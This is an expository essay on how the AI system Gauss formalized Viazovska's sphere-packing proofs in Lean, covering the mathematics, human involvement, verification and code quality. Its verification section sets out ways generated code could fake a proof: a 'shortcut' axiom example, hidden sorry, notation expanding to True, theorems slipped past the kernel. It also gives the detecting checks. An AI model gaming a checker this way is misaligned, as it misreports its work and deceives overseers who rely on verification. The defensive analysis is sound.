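On the day of the announcement, Eric Wieser, a Mathlib maintainer, asked in Hariharan's discussion thread how much people had been involved. Poiroux replied that nobody at the company had given Gauss mathematical hints or changed the blueprint. By contrast, people had rewritten the blueprint for the prime number theorem whenever Gauss got stuck.

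People did make three technical requests:

- They asked Gauss to upgrade the project to a newer version of Lean, 4.28.0. New versions often break old proofs, which then need repair.
- They asked it to convert the files to Lean's module system, in which each file specifies what other files can use.
- They asked it to correct `norm_numI`, the team's tactic for complex arithmetic.

Poiroux added that Gauss received no further hints on how to do any of these. A person made these decisions, as a maintainer normally would, but none of them is a step in the proof that E8 is the densest packing.

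The team had kept editing the repository after Gauss took its copy, so some of the code existed in two conflicting versions. Poiroux chose between them by hand, and accepted the blame for doing some of this badly.

Wieser then asked for the project's history in git, the system that records successive versions of the code. Poiroux named the starting version but said he could not share anything beyond it. As a compromise, Wieser suggested that the company publish all of Gauss's changes as one step and Poiroux's repairs as another. This would at least have separated Gauss's work from Poiroux's without revealing how Gauss arrived at its changes.

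Anyone can compare the starting version with the result and run Lean on both. But without the history, outsiders cannot see how often Gauss failed, whether anyone restarted it, or which lines Poiroux changed. They therefore have only Poiroux's word that Gauss had no mathematical help. I see no particular reason to doubt him, since he volunteered the three requests and his own mistakes, but his word is weaker evidence than the proof itself.

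The five days are calendar time, and could represent the work of a few agents or of thousands. Anand Rao Tadipatri had asked both how long the run took and how far the company had split it among agents working in parallel, but Poiroux answered only the first question.

### How autonomous was it?

The word fits the proving itself because, on Poiroux's account, Gauss received a plan and a set of unproved statements, and nobody told it how to prove them. The plan also left out some steps. In June 2025 Lee noted that the blueprint's passage on contour integrals was almost identical to the one in Viazovska's paper, which omits the difficulty at 1 because a human reader can deal with it. Unless someone expanded that passage before the run, Gauss had to find a formal argument that the blueprint did not contain. However, participants in the public forum had already discussed the main ideas, and it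 is unclear whether Gauss had access to that discussion.

The word does not fit the formalization as a whole. People chose the theorem, decided how to define a packing and a modular form in Lean, and divided the proof into manageable pieces. Birkbeck asked OpenAI's Codex to list the new definitions in Gauss's code, and it found 161. After a brief look, he judged that most were basic, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. Because people had already written the statement of the main theorem and the definitions behind it, Gauss had little chance to make the kind of error in Rute's example at that level.

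How Gauss compares with other AI projects depends on which part you count. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, which partly surveys such systems, is a useful contrast.

 

The 2026 paper describes a mathematical physics project in which one mathematician guided an AI system interactively for ten days. According to Poiroux, Gauss had no such guidance during its five days, but it started from a blueprint and code that people had spent almost two years preparing.

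## How was the 24-dimensional proof formalized in two weeks?

Gauss had a blueprint for dimension 8 but none for dimension 24, because Sphere Packing in Lean covers only the 8-dimensional case. Math, Inc. gave Gauss the 2016 paper by Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska, and reports that it finished the formal proof in two weeks. The paper closely follows Viazovska's earlier argument, so much of what Gauss needed was already in the Lean code for dimension 8, and it had to add the parts where the two proofs differ.

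### A lattice with no vectors of length √2

The points of the Leech lattice have the form (a₁, …, a₂₄)/√8, where the aᵢ are integers that satisfy three conditions:

- They are all even or all odd.
- Their sum is a multiple of 8 if they are even, and 4 more than a multiple of 8 if they are odd.
- For each possible remainder on division by 4, the positions of the aᵢ with that remainder form a word of the Golay code.

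The Golay code is a particular collection of subsets of the 24 positions. Each subset, called a word, has 0, 8, 12, 16 or 24 members.

These conditions exclude every nonzero vector shorter than 2. A vector of length 2 has a₁² + … + a₂₄² = 32, so we need to show that the sum of squares is never smaller:

- If all the aᵢ are odd, the sum of squares is at least 24, and equals 24 only if every aᵢ is ±1. Suppose w of them are +1. Then w is 0, 8, 12, 16 or 24, and the aᵢ add up to 2w − 24, which is a multiple of 8 in every case. This breaks the second condition. So at least one aᵢ is ±3 or larger in size, and the sum of squares is at least 23 + 9 = 32.
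- If all are even but some are not multiples of 4, the Golay code requires at least eight of those, and each has a square of at least 4.
- If all are multiples of 4, a single ±4 would give the wrong sum. There must be at least two nonzero entries, or one of size 8 or more.

The distances between lattice points are therefore √4, √6, √8 and so on. A magic function f and its transform f̂ must vanish at all of these, but neither has to vanish at √2.

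### The same construction with different weights

Cohn and colleagues build f from two functions a and b, with â = a and b̂ = −b, as Viazovska did. For r > 2,

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ z¹⁰ φ(−1/z) e^(πir²z) dz

b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ ψ(z) e^(πir²z) dz

with z running from 0 up the imaginary axis. The exponent 10 comes from the dimension. In 24 dimensions the Fourier transform turns e^(πir²z) into z⁻¹² e^(πir²(−1/z)), and the substitution w = −1/z then gives z⁻¹² dz = w¹⁰ dw. In 8 dimensions the same step gave w² dw. For the paths to change places as before, ψ must have weight −10 instead of −2, and φ must have weight −8 instead of 0.

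The new φ is

φ = (25E₄⁴ − 49E₄E₆² + 48E₂E₄²E₆ − 49E₂²E₄³ + 25E₂²E₆²)/Δ²

= −3657830400 × (q + 86q² + 3750q³ + …).

The identities H₃ = H₂ + H₄ and H₂²H₃²H₄² = 256Δ let us rewrite the 8-dimensional ψ so that the two versions are easy to compare:

| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | H₄³(5H₂² + 5H₂H₄ + 2H₄²)/(2Δ) | H₄⁵(7H₂² + 7H₂H₄ + 2H₄²)/Δ² |
| First term of its series | 1/q | 2/q² |
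| Distance at which the integral for b first diverges | √2 | 2 |

The last two rows are the reason Δ² replaces Δ. In dimension 8, the term 1/q, which is e^(2πt) at z = it, makes the magic function change sign at r² = 2. For the Leech lattice, the sign change must be at r² = 4, so the functions must grow like e^(4πt), or 1/q².

The weight and growth conditions determine φ up to a constant factor. The numerator must have weight 16 and be at most quadratic in E₂, which leaves five unknown coefficients. Its series must start at q³ so that φ starts at q, which gives three equations. A fourth equation rules out a term in te^(4πt), which would destroy the zero at distance 2. Cohn and colleagues first found φ another way, by matching numerical conjectures from Cohn and Miller's *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (2016). This may help explain how they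 finished within a week of Viazovska's announcement.

The second-difference trick works exactly as before, because z¹⁰φ(−1/z) is again a quadratic polynomial in z whose coefficients have period 1. For large t, these coefficients give

t¹⁰ φ(i/t) ≈ −(864/π²) e^(4πt) + (725760/π) t e^(2πt) − (2218752/π²) e^(2πt) + (113218560/π) t − 223140096/π².

The second term has no counterpart in dimension 8. It integrates to a multiple of 1/(r² − 2)², which cancels the double zero of the sine factor at √2. The finished magic function is

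f = −(πi/113218560) a − (i/262080π) b.

It satisfies f(0) = f̂(0) = 1, and both f and f̂ equal 1/156 at √2.

The other even unimodular lattices in dimension 24 explain why those last two values agree. Each of the 23 has some number M of vectors of length √2. In Poisson summation over such a lattice, every term from distance 2 onwards is zero, which leaves

f(0) + M f(√2) = f̂(0) + M f̂(√2).

Since f(0) = f̂(0), the values at √2 must be equal too.

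Near the origin, f begins 1 − (14347/5460)r² and f̂ begins 1 − (205/156)r². Cohn and Miller had conjectured both fractions.

### Three inequalities instead of two

The signs of f and f̂ again depend on inequalities along the imaginary axis. Let

S = H₂⁵(2H₂² + 7H₂H₄ + 7H₄²)/Δ²,

which is positive there. The first two inequalities are

−(432/π²) S(it) < φ(it) < 0 for all t > 0.

The right-hand inequality implies that f(r) ≤ 0 for r ≥ 2. Its 8-dimensional counterpart was easy because φ₀ is a square divided by Δ. The new φ is not of that form, so its sign needs a proof. The left-hand inequality implies that f̂(r) ≥ 0, but only for r ≥ √2.

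Below √2 there is a complication that dimension 8 did not have. For r > √2, f̂(r) is sin²(πr²/2) times the integral of a function B(t) against e^(−πr²t), where

B(t) ≈ (1/39) t e^(2πt) − (10/117π) e^(2πt)

for large t. In dimension 8 all the exponential growth cancelled in B, and the integral converged at every positive distance. Here the terms in e^(4πt) cancel, but the term that keeps f̂ from vanishing at √2 remains, and the integral diverges for smaller r.

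Cohn and colleagues therefore subtract the two growing terms from B for t ≥ 1 and treat them separately. The integral of those terms has an exact formula, which still makes sense below √2:

[(10 − 3π)(2 − r²) + 3] e^(π(2 − r²)) / (117π²(2 − r²)²).

This is positive for r < √2, because 3π is less than 10. The rest of the integral converges, and it cannot be negative if the third inequality holds, namely that B(t) is larger than the two subtracted terms for every t ≥ 1.

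All three hold with some margin. At t = 1, for example, q is about 1/535, so the second term in the series for φ is only 16 percent of the first and has the same sign. But a proof has to bound the whole series for every t.

Cohn and colleagues multiply each expression by Δ², keep the terms below q⁵⁰, and show that the rest amounts to at most 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶. They replace π with fractions slightly above or below it, and bound t in terms of q. This leaves polynomials with rational coefficients. They then use Sturm's theorem, which counts a polynomial's real roots in an interval, to show that none of the polynomials changes sign. For t below 1, they first substitute −1/z for z, as Viazovska did. They do the calculations in exact arithmetic with the computer algebra system PARI/GP.

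Lee later gave algebraic proofs of the 24-dimensional inequalities too, with no approximations. A formalizer therefore had two published routes to choose from.

### Why no other periodic packing is as dense

According to the 2016 theorem, the Leech lattice is the only densest periodic packing, up to scaling and rigid movements such as rotation. The restriction to periodic packings is necessary because removing one ball from the Leech packing gives a non-periodic packing with the same density.

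The proof uses the same Cohn–Elkies argument as in dimension 8, except for the last step. Because φ(it) is strictly negative, the only zeros of f beyond distance 2 are those of the sine factor. A periodic packing of balls of radius 1 that is as dense as the Leech lattice has one centre per unit of volume.

1. As in dimension 8, every squared distance between centres must be an even integer. Here it is at least 4.
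2. Put one centre at the origin. For any two centres x and y, 2⟨x,y⟩ = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|² is even, so ⟨x,y⟩ is an integer. It follows that adding and subtracting centres always gives vectors of even squared length, and the centres generate an even lattice.
3. A lattice whose inner products are all integers has at most one point per unit of volume. The centres already have that density, so they make up the whole lattice, and it is unimodular.
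4. The lattice has no vectors of length √2. By Conway's theorem it is the Leech lattice.

In *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices*, Cohn and Kumar had already proved uniqueness among lattices. *A quantitative stability result for the sphere packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24* (2023) examines whether a packing that is almost as dense as the best one must also be close to it in shape.

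### What the formal theorem covers

A Lean proof that the Leech lattice is the densest packing need not include a proof of uniqueness. In dimension 8, the main theorem of Hariharan and colleagues is that the sphere packing constant equals the density of the E8 packing, which leaves open whether another packing has the same density. Math, Inc. describes the 24-dimensional result similarly, as certifying that the Leech lattice achieves the densest possible arrangement. The company does not mention uniqueness in its announcement, so the announcement is not evidence that Gauss formalized the uniqueness part of the 2016 theorem.

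If the 24-dimensional theorem has the same form as the 8-dimensional one, uniqueness also guards against a mistake in the Lean definition of the Leech lattice. An error in the Golay code, for example, might have produced a different lattice. The theorem says that the density of the defined lattice equals the sphere packing constant in dimension 24. By the 2016 result, this is true only of the Leech lattice, up to scaling and rigid motions, so Lean would not have accepted a proof for any other lattice. The definitions of a packing and of density don't have this protection and must still be right.

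### Two weeks in February

After Han met Hariharan on 30 January 2026, the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project began reviewing the 8-dimensional code in a private repository. They recall that Gauss finished the 24-dimensional proof during this review. They agreed to a joint announcement only once the review had satisfied them, which suggests that the 24-dimensional proof was complete before 23 February.

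The company waited until early March to announce it. Mobrief's *Watershed Moment for AI–human Collaboration in Math* (2026), a news summary, dates IEEE Spectrum's article about the collaboration to 2 March, and Avigad refers to the 24-dimensional announcement in his 3 March essay.

I have found no sign that the team gave the help with dimension 24 that Han had asked for at that meeting. Avigad writes that the company completed the case "without additional input from the team", and the maintainers mention no contribution of their own to it. Han's request suggests that the company expected to need people for dimension 24, though he may have wanted help with reviewing or presenting the result.

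### Did Gauss have only the paper?

"We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux told Scientific American. The company also reports literature searches, which are consistent with his statement if he was referring only to what people gave Gauss.

The paper alone would not have been enough, because its authors wrote it for readers who could look things up:

- It does not define the Leech lattice, but refers to a textbook for a construction.
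- It states the Cohn–Elkies bound without proof.
- It refers to Viazovska's paper for the details of moving the paths, and for the estimates which show that a and b decay fast enough.
- It refers to Cohn and Elkies for the proof of uniqueness.

Gauss could find some of this in the literature, and it had also just completed a formal proof that contained the bound, the estimates and the path arguments. Avigad writes that the 24-dimensional result builds on the 8-dimensional one, and the company counts both as one growing codebase.

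Comparing the two proofs shows how much the earlier code could offer:

| Part of the proof | Available from dimension 8 | Needed for dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Packings and density | Definitions for every dimension | No change |
| Cohn–Elkies bound | A theorem for every dimension | A rescaled magic function |
| The lattice | E8, as a model | The Leech lattice, its shortest distance and its density |
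| Modular forms | E₂, E₄, E₆, Δ, the theta functions and their identities | The new φ and ψ |
| Fourier transform of a and b | Proofs for the same paths | The same arguments with different weights |
| Signs of f and f̂ | Methods for two inequalities | Three new inequalities, and the extra step below √2 |

The first two rows are the clearest cases. The human team had defined `SpherePacking` and `SpherePackingConstant` with the dimension d as a variable, so stating the problem in 24 dimensions required no new definitions. The modular forms don't depend on the dimension of the packing.

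The path argument that had held the human team up also carries over. One of the paths still starts at the point 1, where modular forms are undefined. For a, the function on it is now

(z − 1)¹⁰ φ(−1/(z − 1)) e^(πir²z),

where dimension 8 had φ₀ and the power 2. Both φ and φ₀ begin with a multiple of q, and near z = 1 the tenth power is smaller than the square. So the function still tends to zero inside the wedge, and the two paths have the same integral for the same reason.

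This comparison cannot show which theorems Gauss cited and which it proved again. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss's 8-dimensional code sometimes reproved special cases of results already in Mathlib, so Gauss may have done the same in the 24-dimensional proof.

The older code could help least with the inequalities. Lean does not accept a PARI/GP calculation as a proof, so Gauss had to turn the Sturm argument into steps that the kernel could check, formalize Lee's algebra, or find another route. Neither Poiroux's interview nor the company's announcement identifies the route Gauss took. Viazovska remarked that Gauss seemed to have found a certificate for her computer calculation, but she was referring to dimension 8.

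Gauss had no blueprint for dimension 24, so it had to divide the proof into lemmas and fill in the omitted steps itself. That makes dimension 24 better evidence than dimension 8 that an AI system can formalize a paper. But "only the paper" is a fair description only of the mathematical instructions, because Gauss could also use a complete formal proof of a very similar theorem. A paper in a field with no Lean code would be a much harder test, and Poiroux told Scientific American that many areas still lack the necessary building blocks.

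### How long is the proof?

The published line counts look inconsistent because some cover one dimension and others cover both:

| What the figure covers | Lines of Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 8, before the company added dimension 24 | 70,000 | Math, Inc. |
| Dimension 24 | about 120,000 | Poiroux, in Scientific American |
| Both dimensions, as released | about 200,000 | Math, Inc. |
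| Both dimensions, at the peak | 500,000 | Math, Inc. |

The first two figures add up to 190,000, roughly matching the rounded total. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, but that is probably the total for both dimensions.

The company used Gauss to shorten the code after the peak. Most of the excess must have been in the 24-dimensional part. If the 8-dimensional proof was never much longer than the 80,000 lines of its first complete version, dimension 24 took up more than 400,000 lines at the peak. In that case, Gauss would have removed roughly two-thirds of them, compared with a quarter in dimension 8. After the cuts, the 24-dimensional case still added more lines than the whole 8-dimensional proof contains, even though it could build on the earlier code.

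## How do we know that the formal proofs prove what they claim?

The two proofs together run to about 200,000 lines of Lean, more than anyone is likely to read. Whether to believe them depends on whether Lean's kernel accepts the code, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, and whether the formal argument is the one in Viazovska's paper. The kernel can accept a correct proof even if it proves the wrong statement or uses a completely different argument from the paper's.

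### Does the proof check?

The basic test is to run Lean on the code and see whether it reports an error. But code can pass without containing a real proof, and an AI system that keeps trying until the errors stop might accidentally produce such code. A bogus proof would also be harder to notice here because E8 was already known to be the densest packing in 8 dimensions, so the result wouldn't lead to an absurd conclusion, as a false theorem might.

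The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project looked for such tricks when they reviewed the 8-dimensional code. One of their checks was that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density

theorem main : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := shortcut
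```

Lean accepts this. But the command `#print axioms main` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, even indirectly through other lemmas, so the list would include `shortcut`. An ordinary proof depends on at most three axioms: roughly, that two statements which imply each other are equal, that you can treat equivalent objects as equal (as we do with ½ and 2/4), and that you can choose an element from any nonempty collection.

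The same command exposes a hidden `sorry`, which Lean records as a separate axiom. It also shows whether a proof relies on compiled code for long calculations, a convenient shortcut for proving numerical inequalities. Lean accepts the results of that code as axioms, so a bug in the compiler could produce a false theorem. The maintainers found only the standard axioms, which means that Lean's kernel checked every numerical step in Gauss's 8-dimensional proof.

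The team also searched for "metaprogramming hacks". Lean lets users add their own notation and tactics, so a file could define notation that makes the printed statement of the main theorem expand to something trivial, such as `True`. The kernel would then check only a proof of `True`. A file could also insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending it to the kernel at all. The team couldn't just forbid metaprogramming, because the project had its own tactics and Gauss had corrected one of them.

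A program called lean4checker is meant to catch false theorems that bypass the kernel. When Lean finishes a file, it saves the results in compiled form. lean4checker reads the compiled file and puts each theorem through the kernel again, so a theorem that got in without a valid proof fails. David Renshaw, an engineer at the institute that Avigad directs, ran lean4checker on Gauss's code and did several checks by hand. The program would not catch misleading notation, because the compiled file contains only what the notation expands to. To find misleading notation, the team relied on its own search, which the maintainers call cursory, and on Renshaw's reading.

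lean4checker uses the same kernel as Lean, so a bug in the kernel would get past it too. Independent kernels exist, but the maintainers don't mention running one. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, one reader reported that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find a way to do that. I think this is unlikely for Gauss's proof, which goes through a long series of recognizable lemmas, but a second kernel would be a cheap way to make it less likely still.

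None of these checks depends on who wrote the code, so it doesn't matter here that Poiroux repaired some of it by hand or that the company kept the code's history private. However, the result can depend on which version you check. Three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák looked up the main theorem in the project's main branch and found that its proof was still `sorry`. Birkbeck explained in Hariharan's discussion thread that Gauss's proof was in a pull request that the team had not yet merged.

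The maintainers describe these checks only for dimension 8. But Math, Inc. has published the code for dimension 24, so anyone can run the same tools on it.

### What the theorem says

The main theorem in dimension 8 is

`SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`

Read aloud, it says that the sphere packing constant in dimension 8 equals the density of the E8 packing. To find out what that means, you follow the names back to their definitions, which Hariharan and colleagues print in their paper. Slightly simplified, they are:

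```lean
structure SpherePacking (d : ℕ) where
  centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
  separation : ℝ
  separation_pos : 0 < separation
  centers_dist : ∀ x ∈ centers, ∀ y ∈ centers,
    x ≠ y → separation ≤ dist x y

def balls (S : SpherePacking d) :=
  ⋃ x ∈ S.centers, ball x (S.separation / 2)

def finiteDensity (S : SpherePacking d) (R : ℝ) :=
  volume (S.balls ∩ ball 0 R) / volume (ball 0 R)

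def density (S : SpherePacking d) :=
  limsup S.finiteDensity atTop

def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) :=
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density
```

The first definition bundles the centres and the separation with a proof that the separation is positive and a proof that different centres are at least that far apart. Because the proofs are part of the object, nobody can construct a `SpherePacking` whose balls overlap.

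`balls` is the union of the balls around the centres. In Mathlib a `ball` doesn't include its surface, so two balls that touch have no point in common.

`finiteDensity` is the share of a ball of radius R that the packing fills, and `density` is the limit superior of this share as R grows. `SpherePackingConstant` is the supremum of `density` over all packings, which Lean writes with the symbol `⨆`.

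On the other side of the equation, `E8Packing` is the packing whose centres are the points of the E8 lattice and whose separation is √2. Its definition includes a proof that the points are that far apart. Sphere Packing in Lean's *The E8 lattice* defines the lattice in two ways, by a rule for its coordinates and by a list of eight vectors that generate it. It also calls for a proof that the two definitions agree.

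Some details of the definitions look odd but don't affect the optimal density. The separation doesn't have to be the shortest distance between centres, so the definition admits packings whose balls are smaller than they could be. It also admits packings with only one ball or none. These packings don't change the supremum, because others are denser. When R is zero, `finiteDensity` divides zero by zero, which Lean evaluates as zero. This doesn't affect the limit, which depends only on large R.

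Defining density with the limit superior makes the theorem stronger, because when the share of space a packing fills keeps fluctuating, this definition gives the packing the highest density. If no packing is denser than E8 under this definition, the same is true under definitions that give such packings a lower density.

### Why these few lines are enough

The definitions above take up about a page and build on Mathlib's definitions of real numbers, distance, volume and limits, which many other formalizations rely on. A reader who accepts all of these can ignore the tens of thousands of lines in the proof, because a mistake there can stop the proof from working but can't change the theorem's statement.

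Viazovska's printed formula for the magic function g has a wrong sign and gives ĝ instead. The Cohn–Elkies theorem requires a function that is never positive beyond distance √2, but ĝ is positive almost everywhere there. If someone had copied the printed formula into Lean, the kernel would have rejected every attempt to prove that the function meets this condition until someone corrected the sign.

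The same goes for the 161 definitions that Birkbeck found in Gauss's code. If one of them is badly chosen, some proof is longer or uglier than it should be. The statement of the main theorem doesn't mention any of them. Before Gauss started, people had already written all the definitions that the statement does mention, and the maintainers checked that Gauss had not modified them. Anyone can repeat this check, since the starting version is public.

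### A definition that would ruin the theorem

A mistake in the definitions is far more dangerous. Suppose someone had left out the `/ 2` in the definition of `balls`, so that each ball's radius equaled the separation. The balls of the E8 packing would then have radius √2. Every point of 8-dimensional space is within distance 1 of a lattice point, so these balls would cover all of space, and the density of the E8 packing would be 1.

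The sphere packing constant would be 1 too, because the share of space filled cannot exceed 1. The theorem would then reduce to 1 = 1. Its text would be unchanged, and the kernel would accept a proof that used no modular forms and no magic function.

This mistake actually appears in the blueprint's prose. The definition in *Sphere packings*, from Sphere Packing in Lean, requires the centres to be at least r apart and then gives the balls radius r. Hariharan and colleagues repeat the mistake in the text of their paper, just above Lean code that has the correct radius. A human reader knows what a packing is and corrects the text without noticing, but Lean would have used the radius as written.

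One way to catch such errors is to prove statements that should be true if the definitions are right. For example, the blueprint gives the density of the E8 packing as π⁴/384. If the definition used the wrong radius, this would be false and so unprovable. The blueprint's lemma that enlarging a whole packing leaves its density unchanged would still hold with the wrong radius, so not every such proof would catch the error.

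DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compare this stress-testing to how engineers test software. They quote an email in which Hariharan calls it "certainly not foolproof" but says that careful design and clever tests usually catch the bugs. They also recall a failed early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about prime numbers, in which the definition of "prime" was so restrictive that there were no primes. The proof was still valid, because any statement is true of every member of an empty set.

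The definition of a packing can't be empty in that way, because `E8Packing` is an example of one. The definition of density also has some outside support. Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* states the 3-dimensional problem in Lean for a separate collection, and also uses the limit superior of the share of a large ball that the packing fills. I find the evidence as a whole convincing. The definitions are short, they match the textbook ones, and people wrote them for their own use long before an AI system used them.

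### Proofs that arrive before the paper

Other AI proofs of 2026 have been harder to assess. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a large swarm of agents produced the proof, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Critics disputed whether the formal statement accurately expresses the informal one.

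There was confusion about the informal claim too. Computational Complexity announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Liu points out that OpenAI's proof is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and that mathematicians expect this version to be much easier than the one without a force. Checking the proof with the kernel can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree on exactly what the Lean theorem says and still disagree about whether to call it a solution to the Millennium problem.

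The Lean statements of the sphere-packing theorems could be compared with a published paper, but increasingly the Lean code comes first. Computational Complexity describes researchers using it as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. Liu reports that Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. That is 85 times the length of the two sphere-packing proofs, but a longer proof doesn't make the statement harder to check, and Mathlib already had a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem about fluids breaking down needs many more definitions, any of which could be wrong.

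Most mathematicians don't know Lean, and as one commenter on the blog noted, unless you know Lean, you don't know what you have formalized.

### The Palomar registry

In August 2026 Tao announced that Palomar, a public registry of mathematics verified in Lean, was open for submissions. Avigad's institute and the organization that develops Lean set it up, and Tao and Avigad are on its scientific board. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) had proposed something similar on the Lean forum in February, five days before the sphere-packing announcement. Under that proposal, human experts would confirm that the formal statements match the literature.

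A submission to Palomar separates what people need to read from what they don't. A "challenge file" states the results in Lean, with a `sorry` in place of each proof. A "solution module" contains the proofs and can be any length. A third file describes the results in ordinary language. Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model submission, limits the challenge file to 1,000 lines and lets it build only on Lean, Mathlib and two other libraries. A submitter therefore can't hide a strange definition deep inside the project.

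A tool called Comparator does the mechanical checks. It rebuilds both files in an isolated sandbox, where the submitted code can't tamper with the checker. It then compares the statements, checks the axioms and replays the proof through the kernel, as a project page on Reservoir explains. Palomar also runs two independent kernels. These checks cover everything the sphere-packing team checked in February. They also close the gap that lean4checker leaves, because Comparator compares the compiled statements, which would differ if the notation were misleading.

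A language model then checks whether the description in ordinary language matches the challenge file. This is the weaker of the two checks, and Tao notes that its result can vary from one run to the next. He also notes that the two checks together fall well short of peer review. Their main value may be that a mathematician has to read only a few pages instead of a few hundred thousand lines.

Sphere packing would suit this format well. The challenge file would need little more than the definitions above. It could even omit the E8 lattice if it gave the constant in dimension 8 as π⁴/384, just as Morrison's version of the Kepler conjecture gives the constant as π/√18. That would leave fewer definitions to trust, but the theorem would no longer identify the best packing.

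It is unconfirmed whether anyone has registered either sphere-packing proof with Palomar. The February code would not qualify as it stands, because Palomar requires Lean 4.35 or later and Gauss's 8-dimensional proof uses Lean 4.28. Palomar also requires Lean's module system, but Gauss had already converted the files to it at the company's request.

### Is it Viazovska's argument?

Palomar's form has a question about how a formalization relates to its source, with possible answers including "formalizes", "adapts" and "independently-proves". It is not obvious which answer fits Gauss's 8-dimensional proof.

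DeDeo and Duede use a faulty proof that there is no largest prime to show why this is a separate question. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is a prime larger than N, which is a contradiction. The theorem is true, and Lean users proved it long ago, but this argument is wrong. If N is 5, then M is 121, which is 11 × 11 even though no number from 2 to 5 divides it. The correct proof uses a prime factor of M instead of M itself. So a formal proof of a theorem vindicates an informal proof only if it follows that proof's steps, which DeDeo and Duede call tracking.

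The human team itself planned to depart from Viazovska's paper, since its blueprint uses Lee's proof of the inequalities. Hariharan and colleagues describe the rest as largely faithful to her paper, apart from choices that suit Lean. Viazovska suspects that Gauss found a certificate for her original calculation. If it did, its code follows her paper more closely on the inequalities than the blueprint does.

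The overall design is certainly hers. The Lean functions a and b are her integrals along different paths, people defined them before Gauss began, and Gauss worked from a blueprint whose first version she wrote. But nobody has fully traced the steps in between. DeDeo and Duede count 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and about 20 definitions in her paper, compared with roughly 1,362 definitions and statements in the human team's Lean code just before Gauss finished the proof. Gauss's version is several times longer than the human team's. People who write such code usually know which line of the paper they are translating, but nobody outside the company has a record of this for Gauss's code.

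DeDeo and Duede suggest another sign that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one, which is that each helps to explain the other. Gauss's work has at least one example of this. Viazovska's proof moves the path from the point 1 without comment, and Gauss's argument with the wedge fills that gap instead of avoiding it.

None of this affects whether the theorem is true, but it does affect what we can say about Viazovska's paper. The formal proof shows that E8 is the densest packing in dimension 8, but it doesn't certify every line of the paper, and at least two of those lines contain sign errors. Hariharan and colleagues were still tracing the correspondence when they wrote their own paper, and they add that new proofs might yet complete parts of the project. Renshaw hoped that people would also write commentary on the code, as chess experts did for the games of the AI system AlphaZero.

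## How usable is the code that Gauss wrote, and what has happened to it?

The day after the announcement, the maintainers decided never to merge Gauss's pull request as a whole. They had no doubt that the proof was correct, but they wanted a library that would make future proofs easier, and much of Gauss's code would not have helped with that. They planned to add the useful parts to the project in small, edited pieces. The complete proof was still in a separate archive in mid-2026.

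### What makes formal code reusable?

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a theorem to a function in a computer program. Other code depends on the theorem's statement, not on its proof. A good library therefore has many small, general results, each proved once and cited often.

Definitions need similar treatment. Mathlib builds the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but outside a few files it uses only basic facts about them, such as the rules of arithmetic. Someone could replace the construction, reprove those facts, and leave the rest of the library alone. Programmers call such a set of facts an API.

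Gauss's code has very little of this. One of the 161 new definitions that Birkbeck counted is, slightly simplified,

```lean
def bContourWeight (u : ℝ) (z : ℂ) : ℂ :=
  cexp (π * Complex.I * u * z)
```

This is just a name for the factor e^(πir²z) in the integrals for b, with u in place of r². An API for it might include a lemma that replacing z with z + 1 multiplies the value by e^(πiu). Viazovska uses this fact when she combines three integrals into one. Without such lemmas, you have to replace the name with the formula before you can prove anything. In Hariharan's discussion thread, Buzzard said that definitions like this in some sense make your life worse, although they may help to organize the code. Birkbeck joked that an AI might not mind unfolding definitions all the time.

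People object to proofs that unfold definitions because definitions change. Hariharan, for example, replaced the sloping paths in his definition of the function *a* with right-angled ones. After such a change, someone has to reprove the basic facts about *a*. Proofs that cite only those facts still work, but any proof that unfolds the definition may need repair.

### General statements

Birkbeck found one place where Gauss had written a basic API, for a definition called `cuspWidth`. Gauss proved a few facts about it, such as that it is positive. The cusp width of a group of symmetries is roughly the period of the functions with those symmetries. It is 1 for E₄ and 2 for ψ.

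But Mathlib already had a more general definition. Mathematicians write a move such as z → z + 1 as a 2×2 matrix. Gauss's definition covers only groups of matrices with integer entries and determinant 1, while Mathlib's covers groups of invertible matrices with real entries. For example, the function E₄(2z) repeats every time z increases by ½. The matrix for that shift contains a fraction, so Gauss's definition doesn't apply to the function's full group of symmetries.

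The packing proof doesn't use that case, so the narrow definition was enough for Gauss's purpose. Birkbeck thought that AI systems still have trouble working more generally than their current goal requires.

### Long proofs and repeated ones

Hariharan and colleagues found that some of Gauss's proofs of difficult facts run to hundreds of lines. They also found lemmas that state trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, which `norm_num` can prove directly.

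Long proofs take longer to compile and are harder to repair. They also make useful facts harder to reuse, because in Lean an intermediate claim stated and proved inside one proof can't be cited by another. A person who needs the same claim again will often turn it into a separate lemma, but Gauss often stated and proved it again inside the next proof.

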